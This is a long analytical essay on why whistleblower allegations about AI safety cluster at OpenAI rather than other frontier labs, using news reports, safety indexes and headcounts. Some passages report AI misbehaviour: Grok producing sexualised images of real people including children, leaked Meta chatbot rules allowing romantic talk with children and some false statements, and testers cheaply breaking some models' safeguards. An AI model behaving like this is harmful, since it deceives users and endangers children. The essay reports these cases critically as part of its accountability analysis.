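Meta insiders have a long history of whistleblowing, mostly about social media. Frances Haugen, a product manager, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to US financial regulators and the Wall Street Journal in 2021. The documents included company research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Mark Zuckerberg said she had painted a false picture of the company.

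Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on public policy at Facebook until 2017, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta went to arbitration to stop her promoting it. In April she told a Senate subcommittee that the company had developed censorship tools in the hope of entering China and had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies. She linked those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Meta's Llama models. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality" and said it does not operate its services in China.

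Her evidence is much stronger for the first part of this story than for the second. She had worked on the China plans herself and could cite internal documents about them. But Meta released the first Llama model in 2023, six years after she left, and anyone could download the later versions, so Chinese engineers would not have needed a briefing to use them.

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data and could copy it without leaving a trace, and that the company retaliated against him when he raised the problem with its leaders. Meta said Baig lost his job for poor performance and was distorting the facts. The next day two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told senators that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in its virtual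 reality products. All three made specific allegations under their own names, none of them about a frontier model.

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to make some false statements, provided they admitted the statements were false. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

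Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the leaked document, so its credibility did not depend on an insider's word. This makes it better evidence than almost any resignation letter, but a tally of people who made allegations would leave it out because the leak was anonymous.

Of the five complaints about Meta described here, counting Sattizahn and Savage's as one, three have nothing to do with its AI models. Wynn-Williams's is partly about the models, but secondhand, and the complaint about chatbot rules concerns what an AI product may say to users. The best-known complaint about a frontier model at Meta is Yann LeCun's remark that the company had "fudged" test results for Llama 4, which was about exaggerated performance rather than danger.

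### xAI

Most of xAI's critics have stayed anonymous. In February 2026, after a number of people had left the company, including co-founders, two former employees told The Verge their colleagues had become disillusioned with its disregard for safety. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," one of them said. The other said Elon Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship.

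These are allegations, but outside events made them more believable than two anonymous quotations would usually be. In the preceding weeks, users on X had prompted Grok to generate huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. Musk did not respond directly to the safety claims, but said xAI had reorganised to work faster and had parted ways with some people as a result.

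The Washington Post story, also from February, drew on more than half a dozen sources. It reported that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual content to make Grok more popular, and that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The staffing claim is useful because xAI could easily disprove it by naming a larger team. The company has often answered reporters with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies".

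Business Insider's September 2025 story calls for more caution because only 12 of its more than 30 sources, who worked on a variety of projects, said they had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for sexual material involving children. Counting only those 12 would reduce xAI's minimum total of anonymous sources from 37 to 19, compared with 16 at OpenAI. xAI would probably still have had more sources per employee, since its workforce was smaller, but the difference would no longer be large enough to be conclusive.

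Benjamin De Kraker did make his allegation under his own name. In February 2025 he posted on X his personal ranking of AI models by coding ability, which placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below several of OpenAI's models. He said that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. By his account, the company treated his mention of Grok 3 as a leak of confidential information, although Musk had already talked about the model in public. His allegation concerns how xAI treats its staff's opinions and has no direct bearing on whether its models are safe. The only other well-known named insider is Devin Kim, who took legal action in 2026.

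xAI was also the least represented company when the New York City Council held its hearing in October. According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all agreed to send someone, while SpaceXAI, as the company is now known, responded to a subpoena but was unlikely to send a representative. The whistleblowers on the programme were Coxon, Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, none of them from xAI or Meta.

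### How the complaints differ

Insiders at Google DeepMind object mainly to who its customers are. They accuse Google of breaking public promises about weapons, and outsiders can check those promises against what it later did. At Anthropic, the usual complaint is that sincere people have persuaded themselves to join a race, and even the company's critics tend to praise its intentions. Meta's insiders describe harm to the people who use its products, often with supporting documents. Insiders at xAI say the company made little effort on safety from the start.

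These differences partly reflect what each company promised. Turner could hold Google to its 2018 pledge, and Zarkesh could hold Anthropic to its commitment to pause. xAI promised less, so its former staff had fewer broken commitments to point to, even if its safety work was worse. Counting broken promises therefore makes companies with ambitious promises look bad.

Adding Turner, Kirsch, Liguori and Zarkesh to the fifteen people in the earlier table lowers OpenAI's share of named allegations from 93% to 74% (14 of 19). If De Kraker and Kim also belong on the list, the share falls to 67% (14 of 21).

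The change is larger for the second half of 2026 alone. Of the eight people who made named allegations in those months, four came from OpenAI, three from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both employ several thousand people, so their rates per employee may have been close. Anthropic's rate was about 0.2 per thousand employees (1 ÷ 5,000). Counted by dispute instead of by person, OpenAI had two and Google DeepMind and Anthropic had one each, because OpenAI dismissed three of its critics together and Google's three all objected to military contracts.

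How much OpenAI still stands out depends on whether military work counts as a safety issue. The eleven OpenAI insiders with safety complaints include Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. If her complaint counts, so do those of Turner, Kirsch and Liguori, and OpenAI accounts for eleven of the fifteen insiders. If objections to military contracts are excluded, Kalinowski, Turner and Liguori are removed, and OpenAI accounts for ten of twelve. Kirsch remains because he also doubted that Google could develop superintelligence safely.

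## The view that OpenAI behaved worse

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's share of the allegations is that its insiders had more to report. They say the company made unusually specific promises about safety, then denied resources to the people responsible for keeping them, rushed their tests and closed their teams. Documents support some of these claims, but others still rest on the insiders' word.

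### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

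A New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Whether that broke OpenAI's promise depends on the schedule, which OpenAI never gave. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If the schedule was 5% a year, the team got less than half of what it was promised. If most of the computing power was to come in the fourth year, 1–2% was on schedule, but OpenAI closed the team before the larger share was due.

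OpenAI later gave a different account of who the promise was for. After a group of senators asked about it in 2024, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company". The 2023 announcement had introduced the new team and dedicated the computing power "to this effort", which most readers took to mean the team's work. The published wording therefore supports the accusers' reading. Reports of how much the team received come from anonymous sources, although several of them agree.

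Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources supported his account and said the compute shortage had worsened after the board dispute of November 2023. Another said it had existed from the beginning, which would mean the dispute did not cause the shortage.

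Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then posted a longer statement promising rigorous testing and more safety work as models improved. They put more weight on testing current models than on theories about future ones. Neither Altman nor Brockman denied in these replies that the team had been short of chips.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so a sceptic might discount his opinion of OpenAI's culture. His account of the shortage is harder to dismiss because his colleagues confirmed it. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended his posts by telling OpenAI's staff that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

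### A memo about security

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members. By his account, OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so and later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him.

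OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had checked for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

The same newspaper reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach before Aschenbrenner joined. The breach makes his worry about security more believable, but it does not show why OpenAI fired him. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the memo's contents were without seeing it.

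### Less time for testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week before it launched GPT-4o that May. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed the timing, so the only dispute is over whether a week was enough. That person told the Post that it had been long enough to complete the tests, but also that this was "not the best way to do it".

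In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model, whereas testing of GPT-4 had taken six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. AIWI lists the cut in testing time "from months to days" as evidence that frontier developers are reducing their safety work.

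OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems said that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation may well let a company run the same tests in less time, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4.

METR, an outside evaluator, said in its report on o3 that it had done its work "in a relatively short time". According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies, OpenAI indicated that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". However, no other company in the index disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. The others may do the same or worse, and OpenAI looks bad here partly because it shared this information.

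### Closed teams and economic research

OpenAI does not deny that it closed the teams. It disbanded Superalignment in May 2024 and AGI Readiness that October. AGI Readiness had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team meant to explain and promote the company's mission. AIWI counts two disbanded safety teams in under two years, but the count would be three under a broader definition of a safety team.

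OpenAI described the end of Mission Alignment as routine reorganisation. When it dissolved Superalignment, it said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. That could be an improvement if it brings safety researchers closer to the models OpenAI releases, but it also leaves nobody whose only job is to argue for long-term safety. Kahn's sources said that after Sutskever left, the Superalignment team had no one with enough influence to get it more chips.

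Many of the people who did this work left. Fortune named eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had followed Sutskever and Leike out of the company by August 2024. Most of them made no public accusation. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, a criticism that applies equally to OpenAI's rivals.

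Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI work. No well-known resignation followed, so closing a safety team evidently does not always lead to a public accusation.

The claim about economic research has the least public evidence. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, and that at least two employees had left its economic research team partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in his parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. AIWI goes further and states as fact that OpenAI "suppressed" negative research, without having asked the company.

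OpenAI said that its economists did rigorous work and that it had widened the team's scope after hiring a chief economist. WIRED also obtained a message in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" to hard problems as well as publish research about them. The message shows a change of priorities but does not prove that OpenAI buried a particular finding, and no suppressed paper has become public.

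Together, the accusations make a serious case. OpenAI's public statements, its disclosures and its employees' remarks confirm that it closed the teams, shortened the GPT-4o tests and let staff use models before outside testing was complete. But OpenAI's conduct can explain why allegations have concentrated there only if it was worse than its rivals' conduct, and none of these accusers could see inside all five companies.

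### How outsiders rate the five companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey. Seven academics and governance experts then graded the areas that matched their expertise on the American scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Each decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

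*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will find and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". They gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

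| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall (0–4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
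| SaferAI framework score | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |

OpenAI comes second on both measures, though no company does well. SaferAI's median score across twelve companies was 18%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

The two measures overlap, because the index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence. The index also isn't wholly independent of insiders. Its graders saw reports of alleged retaliation at OpenAI and considered how each company treats whistleblowers, so a company can lose marks for having more public accusers. That should have hurt OpenAI more than most, but leaving out the governance grades, where this evidence appears, would not change its rank relative to the other four companies.

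Both methods reward companies for what they publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify company claims and that its approach may undervalue safety culture. Its graders also have less information about companies that don't respond to its survey, such as xAI this time. SaferAI's researchers checked whether a commitment existed, but could not judge whether the company kept it or whether it would work. For example, they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite a commitment to share its results.

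Because of these blind spots, neither score would necessarily have changed if OpenAI had promised a team 20% of its computing power and delivered 2%. Insiders can see that kind of shortfall, which makes their accounts valuable.

A direct test of the companies' models avoids some of these problems. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared how well four models' safeguards resisted attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while testers broke Google's and xAI's for under $300 each. The comparison did not include Meta. The result is weak evidence about culture or broken promises, but it shows that OpenAI's good marks do not come only from well-written documents.

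### Whether the worst-rated companies draw the most allegations

Fourteen people at OpenAI have made named allegations, compared with three at Google DeepMind, one each at Meta and Anthropic, and at most two at xAI. If conduct drove the allegations, xAI should have the most, followed by Meta, and OpenAI should have fewer than Google DeepMind.

The rank correlation between worse ratings on the index and more named accusers is a rough measure of the mismatch. It would be +1 if a worse rating always went with more accusers, and −1 if it always went with fewer. It is about −0.05 if both doubtful xAI cases count and −0.56 if neither does. Five companies are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a strong link between bad conduct and named allegations should have produced a clearly positive number.

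xAI fits much better when anonymous sources count, since it probably had more of them per employee than OpenAI in the year to February 2026. The index's graders also criticised xAI over Grok's sexualised images of minors. Bad conduct at xAI does seem to have led to complaints, though few of the people who complained gave their names.

Meta fits this view poorly if only complaints about its AI work count, because it has an F for existential safety but only one well-known named accuser. Four other named insiders have accused Meta since 2024 over censorship, data security or children's safety. Including these complaints about its other products would bring its total to five and put it second, as expected from the ratings. But Meta has tens of thousands of employees, so five accusers is still a very low rate.

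Google DeepMind is the hardest case for this explanation to account for. It scores a little below OpenAI on the AI Safety Index and well below it on SaferAI's measure, yet far fewer of its insiders signed the 2024 letter. The graders also had similar complaints about the two companies. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

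The ratings go back to 2024, when the allegations were most concentrated at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute published its first index that December and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, Anthropic a C, xAI a D- and Meta an F. The rankings have changed since then, but OpenAI has never been the worst of these five companies. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth and Meta sixth in the winter 2025 edition, and by July 2026 Meta was fourth and xAI seventh.

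The allegations may also have improved OpenAI's ratings. The company changed its exit terms and published its whistleblowing policy after insiders had embarrassed it, and such policies raise a company's score on the index. A rating made after the scandal may therefore be better than the conduct that caused the scandal deserved. This would help explain a good score in 2026, but not the tie with Google DeepMind in 2024, when OpenAI had had little time to reform.

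The explanation is more convincing if insiders judge their company against its promises rather than its rivals. OpenAI made a numerical pledge to a named team, so its failure to deliver was easy to recognise. If so, a company with decent safety practices could still draw many allegations because it had led its staff to expect better. Anthropic also made ambitious promises, and in February 2026 it abandoned one of the best known.

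### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the protections each one would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. This was in effect a public promise not to build or release a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

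Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without that commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that several former promises became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" but will not necessarily follow alone. One is security strong enough to keep states from stealing its models. Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as binding.

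Anthropic argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that under the old rules, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger a very expensive response, which gave the company a reason not to admit it.

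The old promise was weaker than many people had thought. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

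That makes the retreat comparable to OpenAI's handling of the 20% pledge. Both companies made an impressive safety promise with wording that allowed a lenient reading, and both benefited while the public believed the stricter one. Anthropic's promise was arguably more important, because it governed whether the company would build a dangerous model at all. Landymore pointed out that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they felt it had gone astray.

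The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. One outsider said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company.

The public response from Anthropic insiders was mild. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a long post. He said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied commitments to pause, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. No well-known insider publicly accused the company over the change until Shaya Zarkesh did in November, nine months after the revision and after leaving Anthropic.

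The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. xAI had less to withdraw because its policy was the only one of the five that lacked conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

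When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it allowed itself to relax some requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The revision also removed a requirement to test most fine-tuned versions of its models. Within days, Steven Adler, a former employee, complained on X about the testing change and said OpenAI had left it out of its published list of changes. A larger retreat at Anthropic took nine months to draw an accusation from a named person.

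Broken promises alone therefore cannot account for the difference, but the way the companies broke them might. Anthropic announced its decision, gave its reasons and published the new text, so outsiders could criticize it without help from insiders. Even thezvi, who disliked the change, thought it showed more integrity than breaking the commitment silently later. OpenAI never announced that the Superalignment team would not get its computing power, and the public found out because people who knew about the team's work talked. OpenAI may have drawn more allegations because it was less open about breaking its promises, even if its safety practices were no worse than Google DeepMind's. So far, the evidence for this explanation is a handful of episodes at two companies.

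## The view that OpenAI hired people more likely to object

On this view, OpenAI recruited staff with a written commitment to put humanity's safety ahead of its own success, so it ended up with unusually many people who were relying on that promise. The view assumes that staff complain about a broken promise only if they were relying on it.

### The charter as a recruiting pitch

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed itself to the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. It also promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

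This pitch would have appealed most to people who feared that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and in the late 2010s they had few employers to choose from. Having joined because of the charter, they judged the company by it. OpenAI then became more commercial. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft, and released a mass-market product, ChatGPT, in late 2022. Launch deadlines and revenue targets, which an ordinary technology worker would regard as part of the job, seemed like a betrayal to people who had joined to protect humanity, and some of them said so in public.

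Former employees have described their own recruitment similarly. In April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune, they accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. One of them, Todor Markov, told the court that OpenAI had used its charter as a smokescreen to attract and keep idealistic staff. These statements suited the legal argument, since a broken promise matters more in court if people relied on it. But Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, also told Big Think that Altman sought to align staff through a "quasi-religious sense of purpose".

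The charter also mattered to some people outside the safety teams. When former staff asked two state attorneys general to block the company's restructuring, software engineer Anish Tondwalkar singled out the charter's promise to stand down for a rival, according to Value the Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*.

But OpenAI also argued in its charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating safety would not be enough. An employee who read the whole charter could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had always planned to build powerful models and sell them to pay for the next ones.

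OpenAI has since moved away from the language that attracted these people. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, it wrote of helping the world "build safe AI technology", but the current mission statements of the company and its foundation do not mention safety, as Fortune (2026) reported. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the 2018 charter's promise to assist a rival, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, though the charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later.

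### Who the accusers were

If the argument is right, most of OpenAI's accusers should have joined to work on safety. The table covers the fourteen insiders counted earlier. Its last column is blank for those who have given no well-known reason for joining.

| Critic | Work at OpenAI and background | Stated reason for joining |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment; earlier a safety researcher at DeepMind | Thought it was the best place in the world for this research |
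| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research; earlier studied philosophy and forecast AI progress at nonprofits | Hoped it would become more responsible as it neared AGI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment; earlier studied economics and worked for a charitable fund | |
| William Saunders | Superalignment; earlier an engineer at an AI nonprofit | |
| Suchir Balaji | Gathered training data; joined from university | Hoped AI could cure diseases and stop ageing |
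| Miles Brundage | Policy research, then led AGI Readiness; earlier studied AI policy at Oxford | |
| Joshua Achiam | Safety research, then led Mission Alignment | |
| Steven Adler | Product safety and tests for dangerous capabilities; earlier at an AI policy nonprofit | |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research on how to build and price models; an economist | Wanted to help AI's builders get ahead of the problems it would create |
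| Caitlin Kalinowski | Led robotics hardware; earlier at Apple and Meta | Wanted to bring AI into the physical world |
| David Robinson | Safety Systems | |
| Tomek Korbak | Ways to monitor models' written reasoning; earlier at Anthropic | |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe; earlier led a team at the UK AI Security Institute | |
| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests; a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | |

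Eleven of the fourteen worked on safety, governance or policy. Balaji and Kalinowski did not, and Hitzig, who helped with some early safety policies, could be counted either way. The eleven whose complaints were about safety are not exactly the same people. Achiam worked on safety but objected to subpoenas, while Kalinowski built hardware and objected to a military contract.

Safety staff are a small part of the company. If they were 200 of 4,000 employees, they were about 70 times as likely as other OpenAI employees to make a named allegation ((11 ÷ 200) ÷ (3 ÷ 3,800)). The exact ratio is unreliable because both headcounts changed a lot over the period and 200 may not include governance and policy staff, but more accurate headcounts would not eliminate such a large gap.

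However, the count doesn't show that these people were quicker to take offence. Safety staff would also dominate the list if OpenAI had treated its safety work badly, because they would have been the ones to see it. Leike knew that his team was short of computing power because he ran it.

Their reasons for joining would help separate the two possibilities, but only five of the fourteen have given a well-known one, and Balaji's and Kalinowski's had nothing to do with safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers fired in October 2026, came close to giving one when they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's mission had been "central to our lives". They also wrote that, until the week they were fired, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. By their account, the company had welcomed people who object and then changed the rules, so hiring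 and conduct both played a part.

### The departures of 2024

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff (about 14 of 30) had left by August 2024. The estimate became one of the best-known figures about the company, but it was only one former employee's tally. Kokotajlo made it four months after he left, though he still had friends there. OpenAI gave no figure of its own.

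Named departures roughly support Kokotajlo's figure. Goldman listed ten, including Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and Fortune (2024) had reported three more in May: Kokotajlo himself, Saunders and Aschenbrenner. That makes thirteen, if all of them belonged to his original 30. The figure grew as others repeated it, and by October 2024 Obsolete's *End of an Era* said "more than half" had left.

OpenAI more than doubled its staff in the same period, to 1,700, according to Obsolete. Using Kokotajlo's numbers, the share of staff working on long-term safety fell from about 4% (30 of 770) to about 1% (16 of 1,700).

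His account of why people left is less certain than his count. He described them as "individually giving up" and suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but could not speak for all of them. His own complaint fits the hiring explanation well, because it depended on knowing what OpenAI had earlier planned. He called the company's opposition to a California safety bill "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", the year he joined. Under that plan, companies would test for dangers and make voluntary commitments that could later serve as a model for legislation.

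Many leading AI researchers would not have objected either. Goldman noted that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the idea that AI threatens humanity overhyped. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, which made the company an unlikely employer for anyone who shared Kokotajlo's fears.

Still, only four of the thirteen people who left made a well-known allegation that year. People who were worried enough about AI to work on its long-term risks, and unhappy enough to leave OpenAI, usually did not accuse the company in public.

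### Safety staff at the five companies

A company with more safety staff should have more potential accusers. No company publishes a regular count, and the available figures use different definitions. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a total of about 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

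| Date | Company | Safety staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | OpenAI | About 30 | Kokotajlo's estimate, long-term risk only |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | About 16 | Kokotajlo's estimate, long-term risk only |
| Most of 2025 | xAI | 2 or 3 | The Washington Post's sources |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | About 200 | Mentat's summary of Olson |
| March 2026 | Google DeepMind and Anthropic | About 170 together | The rest of Olson's total |

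OpenAI's rise from 16 to 200 probably comes mostly from a change of definition. Kokotajlo left out people who worked on the safety of existing products, and Olson apparently did not. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide. If all 200 at OpenAI did that kind of research, they would make up a third of the field, so Olson's figure probably includes other jobs.

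No comparable count exists for Meta, but at least ten of its staff who signed a public statement in July 2026 gave job titles in alignment, safety, AI security or preparedness.

The xAI figure supports the hiring explanation. A company with two or three safety staff has hardly anyone in a position like Leike's or Kokotajlo's at OpenAI, which may partly explain why most of xAI's critics were anonymous workers from other teams.

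Google DeepMind and Anthropic are harder to explain this way. Together they had nearly as many safety staff as OpenAI, but only one of their four named accusers, Alex Turner, worked on safety. Based on 2026 headcounts, OpenAI has had one named accuser for every 18 safety staff (200 ÷ 11), and the other two companies have had one for every 170. If hiring alone explained the allegations, these rates should be similar.

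The difference is much smaller in 2026. Four of OpenAI's safety staff made named allegations that year, compared with one at the other two companies combined. Three of the four were part of the same dispute, so OpenAI had two disputes to the other companies' one. The large gap comes from 2024 and 2025, so anyone who attributes it to hiring has to explain why OpenAI's safety staff objected earlier.

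### Anthropic hired from the same community

On this view, Anthropic should have faced similar public allegations from insiders. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because its members did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and felt that those leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some said that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

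OpenAI and Anthropic often recruited from the same community. When Vendrov accepted his job at Anthropic in 2022, his other offer was a contract with OpenAI's governance team. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon did the reverse. Anthropic was still hiring from this community in late 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Even so, Anthropic had no well-known named accuser until Zarkesh in November 2026.

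Defenders of the hiring explanation can reply that the founding of Anthropic had already sorted people by whom they trusted. Those who trusted OpenAI's leaders least had left by early 2021, and the people they went on to hire mostly saw Anthropic as the better alternative. Employees who trust their leaders will read a difficult decision more charitably. (They may also keep quiet out of loyalty, which is a different matter from seeing nothing wrong.)

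The sorting continued for years. When Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) called Anthropic the main beneficiary of researchers' worries about safety at other companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list of Anthropic employees who signed the July 2026 statement. The list includes Leike, Saunders and Markov, as well as Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 letter.

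These four people provide something close to a natural experiment because they have worked for both companies. All four criticised OpenAI or its treatment of critics, and none has made a well-known accusation against Anthropic, even though Leike was working there when it dropped its promise to pause. Their temperaments can hardly have changed, so the companies themselves, or how these people saw them, must matter too. The comparison is not quite fair, because they criticised OpenAI publicly only when they resigned or afterwards, and they still worked at Anthropic in July 2026.

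Anthropic's insiders have made fewer public allegations partly because the company is younger. OpenAI was more than eight years old when Leike and Kokotajlo spoke out in 2024, and Anthropic was under six when Zarkesh did. OpenAI's first split over safety was also quiet. The company announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020 in friendly terms, and the people who left started a competitor without publicly campaigning against their old employer. OpenAI had therefore hired people who cared about safety, and disappointed some of them, years before the allegations began, so something else must have changed by 2024.

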